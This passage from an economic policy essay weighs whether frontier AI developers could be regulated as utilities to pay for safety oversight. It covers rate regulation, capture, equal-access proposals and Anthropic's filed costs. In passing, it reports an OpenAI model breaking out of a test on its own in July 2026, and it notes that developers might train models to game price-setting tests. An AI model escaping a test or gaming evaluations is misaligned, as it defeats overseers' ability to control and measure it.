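Stigler's theory does not easily explain why commissions usually approve smaller price increases than utilities request, or why Georgia's commission made shareholders absorb billions of dollars of the cost of the Vogtle reactors. Some of the cuts to requested increases may be for show, since a company that expects a cut can ask for more than it needs. Even with these cuts, allowed returns have tended to exceed what investors require.

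Politics can also push regulators away from the industry. In November 2026, a Minnesota commissioner suggested that utilities take a break from rate cases because filing one was "really painful" (Howland, 2026, *Utilities should consider 'taking a breather' from rate cases*). The president of the national association of commissioners told colleagues that customers and newly elected leaders were questioning the basic approach to regulation (Howland, 2026, *Inside the 'pressure cooker'*).

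Utility law also makes companies do things they would not choose to. Utilities in many states have to help poor customers with their bills, in addition to serving remote homes. The legal scholar Richard Posner pointed out in 1971 that regulation often works like a tax, with some customers paying extra so that others get a service for less than it costs. This is an encouraging precedent for AI oversight, which would also use customers' bills to pay for a public purpose. But rural customers and poor households can vote for politicians who protect their benefits. The people AI oversight protects may never learn that it did, so they are less likely to organise.

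### When a regulator is too strict

A regulator can also do damage by holding prices too low. Once a company has built something expensive, it can't get the money back by closing it, so the regulator can cut prices to little more than the running costs and the company will keep operating.

Suppose the AI provider is considering a secure data centre that costs $1 billion to build and $30 million a year to run. Its investors need another $120 million a year to recover their money with a return. Once the centre is built, though, the provider would keep running it for anything above $30 million a year. If investors see a one-in-five chance that a future regulator will pay only the running costs, they will want $150 million a year in the other cases. Either customers then pay an extra $30 million a year because investors don't trust the regulator, or the provider doesn't build the centre. This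 fear might explain part of the generous returns that utilities receive.

During the 1980s, American state commissions refused to let electricity companies charge customers for about $19 billion of investment, mostly in nuclear plants. Many companies had begun building nuclear plants when demand was growing fast, then faced slower growth, high interest rates and stricter safety rules after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1985 New York's commission disallowed about $1.4 billion spent on the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service.

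Some of these companies had managed construction badly, so the disallowances were not necessarily unfair. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Mayo later found that companies invested less after a disallowance, but that most other companies under the same commissions did not reduce their investment unless they also owned nuclear plants. Investors seem to have viewed the disallowances mainly as punishment for particular projects.

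*The choice of technology and capital structure under rate regulation* (Spiegel, 1996) models how a company protects itself when the regulator can't promise future prices. The company chooses its technology, then raises money from investors, and then the regulator sets the price. A regulator who wants to help customers will set it close to the cost of producing one more unit. Equipment that is expensive to buy but cheap to run would earn the company a low price, so it prefers equipment that is cheaper to buy and more expensive to run.

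This is nearly the opposite of the Averch-Johnson effect. Spiegel cites figures from 144 electric utilities that fit the prediction. In 1972, investor-owned companies spent 27.5% more on fuel than cooperatives and 9.5% more than government-owned utilities. Other differences between the utilities could also explain the gaps.

Debt reduces the problem in Spiegel's model. The regulator keeps prices higher if low prices might push the company into financial trouble, which would be costly for everyone. Regulatory lag also helps, because it delays any price cut.

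An AI provider that distrusted its regulator might therefore rent monitoring chips instead of buying them, and put off building secure data centres. Chips are less exposed to policy changes than power plants are, because they wear out in a few years, before many regulators would change course. The model itself would be the riskiest investment, because nearly all the training cost comes before the first sale, and the provider would keep selling the finished model at any price that covered the computing needed to run it.

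Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu estimated how this problem affects American electricity distribution, and found that companies invest too little in equipment that would prevent power cuts. They also found that regulators in more conservative states allowed higher returns, which encourage investment, but that utilities there lost more electricity on the way to customers, a sign of weaker management. A generous regulator may therefore get more equipment but less effort. An AI oversight monopoly might likewise install many monitoring chips but not check their alerts carefully.

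Utilities can earn too much on past investment and still invest too little, because they may be afraid to begin a particular new project. Even a regulator who avoided both excess returns and underinvestment on average could allow each in different places.

### The people doing the checking

American state commissions together oversee about $200 billion of utility spending a year, or about $4 billion each on average, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking State Regulators in Climate and Affordability Agendas* (2026). California's commission has well over 1,000 staff, while some small states' commissions have a few dozen. The federation considers most commissions understaffed and describes them as reactive because utilities decide when to file a case and what to propose.

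More staff alone wouldn't solve the problem. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists noted that commissions often rely on the utility's own analysis, or hire consultants for a single case and lose their knowledge when it ends. It proposed that Congress create a federal centre, run by one or more national laboratories, to lend experts to the states, maintain shared computer models and train new specialists. The centre would pay enough to compete with utilities and their consultants. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, though each commission would still decide what to do with their advice.

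Government bodies that test AI models are smaller than the best-funded regulators of older industries:

| Body | Approximate resources |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, United States, 2024 | 2,800 staff, nearly $1 billion a year |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, United States, 2024 | 1,500 staff, just over $500 million a year |
| AI Security Institute, Britain, 2025 | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year |
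| AI Safety Institute, United States, 2024 | Up to $10 million from Congress |

The British institute's budget equaled a little more than one day of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The British and American institutes test models, largely with the developers' cooperation, but they don't set prices or decide whether a company's spending was reasonable. A regulator of a sheltered AI provider would have to do all three, and would need the legal power to demand access.

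Raising money might be easier for the regulator than hiring and keeping skilled engineers. A 1% levy would raise $150 million a year from the hypothetical provider alone, considerably more than Britain spends on its institute. But the regulator would also have to persuade engineers to leave the provider, or never join it, and to stay after the provider offered them more money.

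## Proposals to regulate AI providers as utilities

Many people have proposed regulating AI companies as utilities, but few of them want to protect a company from competition so that it can afford oversight. Most would use utility law to help smaller companies compete with the largest AI providers.

The proposals usually divide the industry into four layers. Companies such as Nvidia design chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers that contain those chips. Frontier developers use the computers to train and run models, and other businesses build applications, such as coding assistants, on top of the models. Sitaraman treats which layer to regulate and which legal tool to use as the two main questions, and points out that utility law never had one set of rules for every industry.

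### What Altman meant by a utility

In March 2026, Sam Altman talked about intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water, meaning that OpenAI would meter it and charge customers for what they used. He didn't offer to let a regulator set OpenAI's prices, and metered billing wouldn't stop another developer from undercutting them.

### Equal access and separate businesses

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), is one of the most detailed proposals. They argue that a few companies control the chips, cloud computing and models that everyone else needs, and can use that control to favour their own products.

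They recommend three main tools from utility law. Structural separation bars a company from operating in certain lines of business at the same time. Equal-access rules allow this but require the company to serve every customer, including its own subsidiaries, on the same terms. Interoperability rules make it easier to switch suppliers, for example by having model developers accept requests from applications in a common format.

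In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so a railway that owned a coal mine couldn't favour its own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a similar separation between cloud computing and the businesses that depend on it.

Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant built on another company's model. For each customer, it pays the model's developer $60 a month and spends another $30 on everything else, so it has to charge at least $90 to break even. The developer sells its own assistant for $85. Running the model costs the developer only $20 per customer, and its other costs are also $30, so it makes $35 a month on each customer at a price the start-up can't match without losing money.

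An equal-price rule might not help much. The developer could charge its own assistant $60 on paper. The assistant would show a loss of $5 per customer, but the company as a whole would still make $35. If the law made the developer sell its assistant business, the new owner would bear the $5 loss and have to raise the price. Narechania and Sitaraman also consider separation easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns, not every price it charges.

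Antitrust law is unlikely to help the start-up. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from internet providers, who said that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Court held that because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all, it had no duty to set prices that let them make a profit.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) focuses on models and proposes to ban developers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including their own products. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied on an Anthropic model. When reports in 2025 suggested that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access. Anthropic's executives said they wanted to avoid helping OpenAI, but Anthropic also sold a competing assistant. *To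 unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) recommends a similar ban.

A neutrality rule would have to allow oversight. A developer that detects a customer using its model to plan an attack should be able to cut that customer off, and Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a developer can legitimately refuse to serve criminals. But a developer could use safety as an excuse to cut off a rival, much as AT&T cited network reliability when it banned other companies' devices, so someone outside the developer would need the power to check its reasons.

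Other proposals focus on the cloud. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* compares cloud companies with early railways, which gave large customers such as Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid full price. Regulators later required standard accounts and more open price lists. Standard accounts could also help with AI oversight, because a regulator can't compare developers' oversight spending if each developer calculates it differently.

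The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises two broader plans. One, from 2025, would impose separation, neutrality and interoperability requirements on cloud companies and legally designate them as critical infrastructure. The other, from March 2026, is for Congress to use after a financial crash in AI. It would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and impose an AI version of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

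These proposals are similar partly because many come from the same group, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Sitaraman directs it, and Ramzanali runs its work on AI and technology policy. The agreement among the papers is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than their number suggests.

### Safety and quality standards

Some supporters of utility regulation worry more about safety. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a 2025 Jacobin essay, cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The essay compares large AI models to electricity infrastructure and also calls for a public jobs programme for workers whom AI displaces.

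In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek expected a few companies at most to dominate the market for the most capable models. Customers who found a model unsafe or unreliable would then have few alternatives, so its developer would be under little pressure to improve it. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to make up for this by setting standards for safety, privacy, reliability, interoperability and non-discrimination, and antitrust authorities to keep the market open to newcomers.

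Their proposal comes close to making AI oversight a legal duty, but a standard does not provide the money to meet it. A standard might still work without a franchise, because no developer could gain by skipping it if all had to meet the same standard. However, a developer already losing money could have trouble paying, and a regulator might hesitate to enforce an expensive standard against it.

Narechania and Sitaraman also connect market structure to safety. Competition might push developers to make their products more accurate, and where there is too little competition, a regulator could require better quality. This would help most with faults that customers notice. To address harm to other people, they suggest that governments could make cloud companies or model developers liable for what their customers do, which would give these companies a reason to screen customers. They say governments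 could also require a licence to use the cloud or a model, but acknowledge that this might make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

Screening and licensing would mainly prevent people from misusing a model. They would do less to stop a model from breaking out of a test by itself, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, because no customer is involved.

### Whether anyone proposes a guaranteed return

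Narechania and Sitaraman describe traditional price regulation, including the allowed return. But when they apply utility law to AI, they call for equal and public prices without asking a regulator to set the price level. A rule that makes a developer charge every customer the same price, say $10, doesn't ensure that $10 covers the cost of oversight, and it doesn't stop a rival from charging $9.

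They don't ask for a franchise either. An earlier draft of the article, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), had a section on entry restrictions and licensing requirements, but the published version does not. In *It's time for the government to regulate AI*, Sitaraman and Narechania (2024) accept that a neighbourhood doesn't need a dozen competing electricity companies, provided that the government closely regulates the one it has. For AI, though, they recommend separation and equal treatment.

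*Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, a 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, comes closer to the old utility bargain. Bryson proposes that groups of governments regulate large technology companies by treaty. The companies would pay the places that supply their data, infrastructure and educated workers, and in return would get stable costs, laws and access to infrastructure. Bryson doesn't propose regulated prices or an allowed return, and the payments would compensate the public in general instead of funding oversight.

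The table shows which tools have support.

| Tool | What it does | Who proposes it for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal access | Makes a provider treat similar customers alike | Narechania and Sitaraman; Ramzanali and Rajan; Ramzanali and Wheeler |
| Separation of business lines | Keeps a provider out of its customers' markets | Narechania and Sitaraman, most notably for the cloud |
| Safety and quality standards | Set a minimum that providers must meet | Vipra and Korinek |
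| Entry control | Keeps new competitors out | A section in Narechania and Sitaraman's 2023 draft, absent from the published article |
| Price regulation | Limits what a provider can charge | Narechania and Sitaraman describe it, but ask only for equal, public prices |
| Allowed return | Lets a provider recover its costs and earn a set percentage on its capital | Apparently none of the leading proposals |

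Using a guaranteed return to pay for AI oversight is therefore an extension of these proposals, which don't include it. Support for treating AI as a utility is growing, but most supporters aren't calling for a protected monopoly.

If cloud companies were regulated as utilities, a regulator could fund AI oversight through a levy on their bills to model developers. A developer with its own data centres would escape the levy unless the law covered those too.

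### Slower innovation

Critics of technology regulation often warn that it slows innovation. Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer, whom Narechania and Sitaraman quote, argued in 2018 for "permissionless innovation", which lets people develop AI mostly without prior approval.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that dominant companies can discourage innovation too. Investors may refuse to fund a start-up in a "kill zone", a market where they expect a large platform to drive out any newcomer. The internet is their main example of regulation that helped innovation. Rules kept the companies that carried internet traffic from favouring their own services, and businesses that used the network grew exceptionally fast.

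Bell's patents also support their view, since small companies built more on Bell's inventions once it had to license them free of charge. But both examples mainly concern the companies that gained access, so they are weaker evidence about whether the owner of a network or a model would keep investing in it. In a 2004 case involving Verizon, the Supreme Court worried that making a company share the source of its advantage might weaken the incentive to invest for both the company and its rivals.

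A developer that had to serve its competitors on equal terms, with no assurance of recovering its costs, might spend less on oversight. Utility regulation traditionally addresses this risk with a guaranteed return, as it did for Bell, but the equal-access proposals for AI mostly omit one.

Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a possible alliance between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain the largest technology companies and slow AI development. The alternative is a coalition that wants faster adoption. Utility regulation doesn't naturally belong to either side. Sitaraman points out that governments have often used it to speed up an industry's growth, for example to build large, reliable electricity systems.

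Others fear that restraining American developers would help China. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) replies that publicly owned computing and models, together with utility-style regulation of private companies, would do more for national security. But this argument depends partly on regulation increasing competition, so it would be hard to use in defence of a monopoly protected from competition.

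### A fast-changing industry

AI may also change too quickly for regulators to keep up, though Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the industry's basic structure has stayed fairly stable even as the technology has improved.

Figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Ramzanali and Rajan cite, support both sides to some extent. OpenAI's share of the market for business access to models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025. By then Anthropic led with 40%, and Google had 21%. The leader had changed within two years, but these three companies together still held 88% of the market.

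A government can apply an equal-access rule to whichever companies are in the lead, but to grant a franchise it has to choose one company, and in 2023 it could easily have picked one that was about to fall behind.

Some opponents of regulation think that frequent changes in which company leads the market protect customers well enough, because a company that overcharges will soon lose them to a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another dominates for a few months. A start-up that loses access to the best model for those months may not survive long enough to use the next one.

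Competition from freely downloadable models might also restrain the largest developers. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that these models would be enough on their own, because their developers still depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. They also note that Linux, a free operating system, has never seriously challenged Microsoft Windows. But Linux became very successful on the computers that run websites, so a free product can succeed in one market even if it fails in another.

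### Protected incumbents and capture

Utility regulation can end up protecting the companies it is supposed to control. Sitaraman acknowledges that some people regard the field as a product of regulatory capture, because businesses can benefit from it. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that waiting to regulate could make the problem worse by giving AI companies time to build economic and political power.

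*A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI companies and their supporters put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 American elections. That is far more than FirstEnergy spent to win its nuclear subsidy in Ohio.

Bryson wants a treaty system that avoids capture and lets no single government block a decision. For example, decisions might need the agreement of governments representing 70% of the population covered. But Bryson also thinks the companies should help shape the laws that regulate them. Their knowledge would help regulators, though the companies would also get an early chance to weaken the rules.

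The replies to this objection work better for equal access than for a monopoly franchise. Equal access requires a dominant company to give something up by treating its rivals fairly, and those rivals will usually complain to regulators if it doesn't. A franchise removes the rivals who would complain and gives the company a valuable privilege to lobby for.

### A poor fit for the problem

Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* (2026) that utility law addresses only some of the things that can go wrong in AI. It works well for deciding who gets access to a service and on what terms, but less well for governing how a company designs the service and what inputs it uses. For example, a traditional commission makes sure that a household can get electricity at a fair price but largely leaves the company to choose between coal and wind.

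Cohen considers data the most important input to AI. Models sometimes present invented information as fact or produce antisocial content. Cohen traces both problems partly to training on material from the internet, where platforms collect data about people's behaviour and encourage particular kinds of content. Giving more people access to such a model on fair terms would not fix these problems. A developer with a guaranteed return might also charge customers for monitoring to catch faults that better data would have prevented.

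Cohen also draws a lesson from the energy and water industries, where companies that benefit from existing regulation have been among the loudest opponents of cleaner or less wasteful systems. A sheltered AI provider might do the same. If a safer way of building models needed different equipment, the provider could have billions of dollars of older equipment in its rate base and a strong reason to keep using it.

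Cohen still supports wider access to data centres and computing, but wants other laws alongside it. Developers would have to disclose where their data came from and how they organised it, and the government would enforce this instead of trusting the companies or private auditors. Cohen also looks to environmental law. In the United States, the Clean Air Act limits power plant emissions, while utility commissions regulate prices.

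That division of work would suit the funding argument well. As with the pollution controls in Fowlie's study, a safety agency could decide what oversight a developer must carry out, and a utility commission could decide how customers would pay for it. The commission wouldn't need to know what good oversight looks like, though the safety agency still would.

### Federal rules and public ownership

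Governments can regulate AI developers without turning them into utilities. The federal frameworks that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 concern national rules for AI, which can apply to competing companies that set their own prices. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. A regulator could then examine how a developer oversees all its work, including research models it never sells, but the developer would still have to find the money for that oversight.

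Public ownership would change who receives the profits. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposes that a public fund hold half of each large AI company so that Americans share in the gains. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested public funds with stakes in AI, though he doesn't quote either as offering half its shares.

In *Will AI become a public utility?* (The Sun Daily, 2026), Reuters columnist Mike Dolan asks whether government stakes in AI companies could turn them into "quasi-utilities". President Trump had said he would look into the idea. His administration had already bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake whose value had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. Dolan uses "utility" to mean a company that the state partly owns or controls. He doesn't call for regulated prices, equal access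 or an allowed return, and he mentions that taxpayers could lose money if the investments do badly.

A government that owned half of a developer could press it to spend more on oversight, but would also share in the savings if the developer spent less. If the hypothetical AI provider cut its oversight staff by $300 million a year, the public's share of the extra profit would be $150 million a year. Officials who had promised to spend that money on something popular might not look closely at the cuts that produced it.

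Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that it would be better for public institutions to build AI themselves, partly because a public competitor could push companies to behave more responsibly. A public developer could pay for oversight without having to satisfy shareholders, but it would depend on legislators for its budget. It would put the most pressure on private developers if its models were nearly as good as theirs, but such models would be expensive to build.

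## Whether frontier AI could be run as a sheltered monopoly

Governments usually justify a franchise by arguing that one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. Frontier AI partly fits that argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that developers spend heavily before the first sale and little on each further query, so the average cost per user falls as more people use a system. But in late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all selling models close to the frontier, so a government that wanted a single provider would have to shut the others out.

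### Economies of scale in a crowded market

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, shows outsiders the company's costs in detail. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Total spending on computing and infrastructure was about $8.9 billion, according to figures from 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. Most of the remaining $6.5 billion presumably went to research and training. Kahn gives a higher figure for research, $9.7 billion, which may include other costs.

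If two identical companies split Anthropic's customers and each spent $6.5 billion on research, their combined costs would be $15.4 billion, 73% more than the $8.9 billion for a single company. Serving these customers therefore looks like a natural monopoly by the test applied to water companies.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives another reason to expect a monopoly. In its model, customers' use of an AI system produces data that improves the system, which then attracts more customers. If this effect is strong enough compared with how quickly the data goes out of date, the industry tips toward a single firm. The paper's remedy is to tax data or make companies share it, which would keep the market open.

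So far, no single company has come to dominate the market for AI models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business use of AI models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at different times during 2025, and the leading model typically kept its lead for only a few months. The number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, but nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number of developers selling closed models stayed at 10 from April, so entry at the expensive end of the market may be much harder.

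Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, about what it would do if a market went from two equal-sized companies to five. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still calls the market highly oligopolistic but finds that the leading firms are under strong pressure.

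A second developer also sells something different from the first, so it is less wasteful than a second set of water pipes. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use, and that models with similar test scores were often preferred for different jobs. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a new model rarely draws most of its demand from another developer's users. Part of the extra $6.5 billion in the two-company example would therefore buy variety that customers want.

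Rising training costs could still reduce the number of competitors. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. But it also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched an earlier OpenAI model at a reported training cost of under $6 million, though that figure probably leaves out earlier experiments. Revenue has also grown quickly, and a market that grows faster than its fixed costs can support more companies. Anthropic's revenue was 13 times higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, while its spending on computing was only about four times higher.

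Frontier AI has large economies of scale, but the evidence suggests it is not a natural monopoly today. A franchise would need some other justification, such as the value of the oversight it would fund.

### Whether competition has driven prices down

Competition matters less to the funding argument if developers can already charge enough to pay for oversight. Prices have fallen unevenly. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of 2023's market-leading capability has since fallen about a thousandfold. Du found that the price of cheap models halves about every 1.1 years, but found no clear downward trend for flagship models.

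Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they consistently had less than 30% of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found almost no relationship between a model's price and its usage, and concluded that closed developers keep their pricing power for important work. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, so a bank or hospital might behave differently.

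Many businesses can switch models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those businesses still sent over 90% of their usage to one model, which suggests they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among several models.

However, even the leading developers have had to cut prices. Price reductions on new models and contract discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is more than the $375 million a quarter ($1.5 billion a year) that the invented provider budgets for oversight staff.

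### What a franchise would have to forbid

A telephone monopoly is relatively easy to protect. A rival has to string wires along public streets or, as MCI did, obtain radio frequencies and then connect to the monopoly's local lines, and regulators can refuse permission at each step. A rival AI company needs none of these permissions, because it can reach customers through the internet connections they already have.

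To give one American developer a real monopoly, the law would at least have to stop other companies from training frontier models in the United States and stop Americans from buying access to foreign models over the internet or running downloaded models.

The ban on training would be the easiest to enforce, because frontier training needs large data centres full of specialised chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers could sell the most advanced chips first, or even exclusively, to a single project that private companies run with the United States and its allies. Other developers could still train smaller models. But if training methods keep improving, a model below the legal limit could eventually match an older one above it, so the government would have to keep lowering the limit.

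Access to foreign AI is harder to stop, though a ban wouldn't have to catch everyone. About 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supply 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. A regulator could audit customers that spend that much, and most would probably obey. Some might instead move their AI work to an office abroad.

Downloaded models are the hardest to control, since a government can't recall copies people already have. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. In late 2025, 14 such models were each available from at least ten companies. A ban on publishing or possessing model files would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States, where a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code.

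The franchise might survive even if some customers can buy elsewhere. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model costs $10 for a given amount of work and an open one with similar test scores costs $1, a customer who still chooses the closed model is unlikely to leave over a 50-cent oversight charge. Another closed developer selling at $10 without the charge would be a more serious threat. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reaches a similar conclusion. In its model of the market, customers with the most valuable work stay with premium models, those with the least valuable work choose cheap open ones, and developers cut prices mainly to keep the customers in between.

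A monopoly that added a modest charge might therefore need protection mainly from other closed developers, though that could change if open models caught up. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that newcomers would find it easier to reach the frontier if larger training runs stopped producing gains.

The government would also have to decide what happens to the losing developers. AT&T bought many of its competitors over several decades, but a frontier franchise would have to close or merge some of the world's most valuable companies at once. According to 吕, Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which only about $214 billion is conditional or can be cancelled before the arrangement starts. If another company won the franchise, Anthropic's investors and suppliers would demand compensation, and either taxpayers or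 the winner's customers would have to pay it.

### Can a regulator work out the prices?

If the monopoly stayed protected from competition, a commission would still have to apply the revenue formula, which adds running costs, depreciation, taxes and a return on the rate base. Each part is harder to calculate for an AI developer than for a water company.

#### The rate base

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses, and most of the capital is on other companies' books. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that hadn't yet started.

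At the invented provider's 10% return, $482 million of equipment would earn Anthropic about $48 million a year, which is little for a company with revenue of $16.3 billion in six months. The return would be much larger if the regulator counted leases as capital. Anthropic has begun leasing computers for dedicated data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years before interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If all those leases began together and the regulator included them in the rate base, a 10% return would average $7.5 billion a year, though part of that would only cover interest.

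Models raise a similar problem. A developer that spends $6 billion on training every year could ask to recover each year's cost over one year or over five. Customers eventually repay $6 billion a year in both cases, but the allowed return is very different:

| Recovery period | Unrecovered training cost at start of year | Return at 10% | Customers pay each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | $6 billion | $0.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
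| Five years, once five runs overlap | $18 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.8 billion |

Under the five-year plan, $12 billion of the $18 billion is for models from earlier years. If a model leads for only a few months, customers would be paying for several models that hardly anyone uses. A one-year plan looks more realistic, but prices would jump whenever the developer trained a much more expensive model.

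#### Running costs

An AI developer's costs may change too quickly for a test year to be of much use in setting rates. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. A commission that relied on second-quarter spending would have underestimated the next quarter's by more than $4 billion, and its hearings would still have been under way.

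The regulator would also have to decide which of those costs were reasonable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter spending went on computing that Anthropic had rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. The company might have planned badly, or it might have sensibly avoided committing to computers it wouldn't need.

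Long contracts carry the opposite risk, which is that the company must pay for computers its customers no longer need. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of $630 billion in infrastructure deals. Its customers can mostly reduce their use or leave with little notice. If demand fell, the commission would have to raise rates for the remaining customers to cover the idle computers, which might drive more customers away.

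Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are also its competitors, investors and customers. State commissions had trouble telling whether Western Electric overcharged the Bell companies, and the regulator of an AI provider would have to examine similar relationships with some of the world's largest companies.

#### The unit of sale

A kilowatt-hour of electricity does the same work every year, but AI developers mostly charge by the token, and a token from a new model may be worth much more than one from last year's. The median score of the models businesses used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025 on a common index of test results, according to the 2026 version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, which the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes.

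Fixing the price per token wouldn't control the price of a finished job. If a new model costs the same per token but uses twice as many tokens to write a piece of software, the customer's bill doubles even though the developer has obeyed the rule. Models that reason at length before answering make this more likely, and Du found that their tokens also cost about 31.5 times as much on average.

The regulator could try to set a price for a given level of ability. But Demirer and colleagues warn that a one-point gain at one end of their index may not mean the same as one at the other. Developers would also have a strong reason to train their models for whatever test determined the price.

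Regulating each model separately would be simpler. Closed developers already tend to keep a model at its launch price, so a commission could approve each model's price once, at launch. It would need to decide within days or weeks to avoid delaying new models.

#### Shared costs

The commission would also have to decide how to divide shared costs among customers. If it divided $1 billion of Anthropic's oversight costs in proportion to revenue, the company's 11,900 large customers would pay an average of about $62,000 each and its roughly 40 million smaller customers about $6.50 each, based on customer figures from Sacra. If it divided the costs equally, every customer would pay about $25.

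Charging by revenue is fairer here, but it makes the developer depend on a few buyers. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Any of them could threaten to leave or ask the commission for a discount.

### Which developers make money

A limit on returns takes money from a company that earns more than the limit, and few frontier developers do. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that profits remain elusive for Anthropic's rivals too. Google as a whole is an exception because it can pay for AI from its advertising profits, but those profits are little evidence of whether its models make money.

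Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Those charges were $2 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit without them. But share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so leaving it out makes the business look healthier than it is. Anthropic's much larger net losses, including $23.3 billion in the third quarter, are weak evidence of whether it can afford oversight, because they come mostly from an accounting rule about notes that investors can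 convert into shares.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Its operating loss in the second quarter was almost twice its revenue of $6.7 billion. To break even at the same level of use, it would have had to charge about 2.8 times as much, before adding anything for oversight. A franchise might let it spend less on research because it would have no rivals, but it has no profits that a regulator could redirect to oversight. The money would have to come from higher prices or, as now, from investors. Investors may be getting more cautious. 吕 relays market reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

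### How much prices would have to rise

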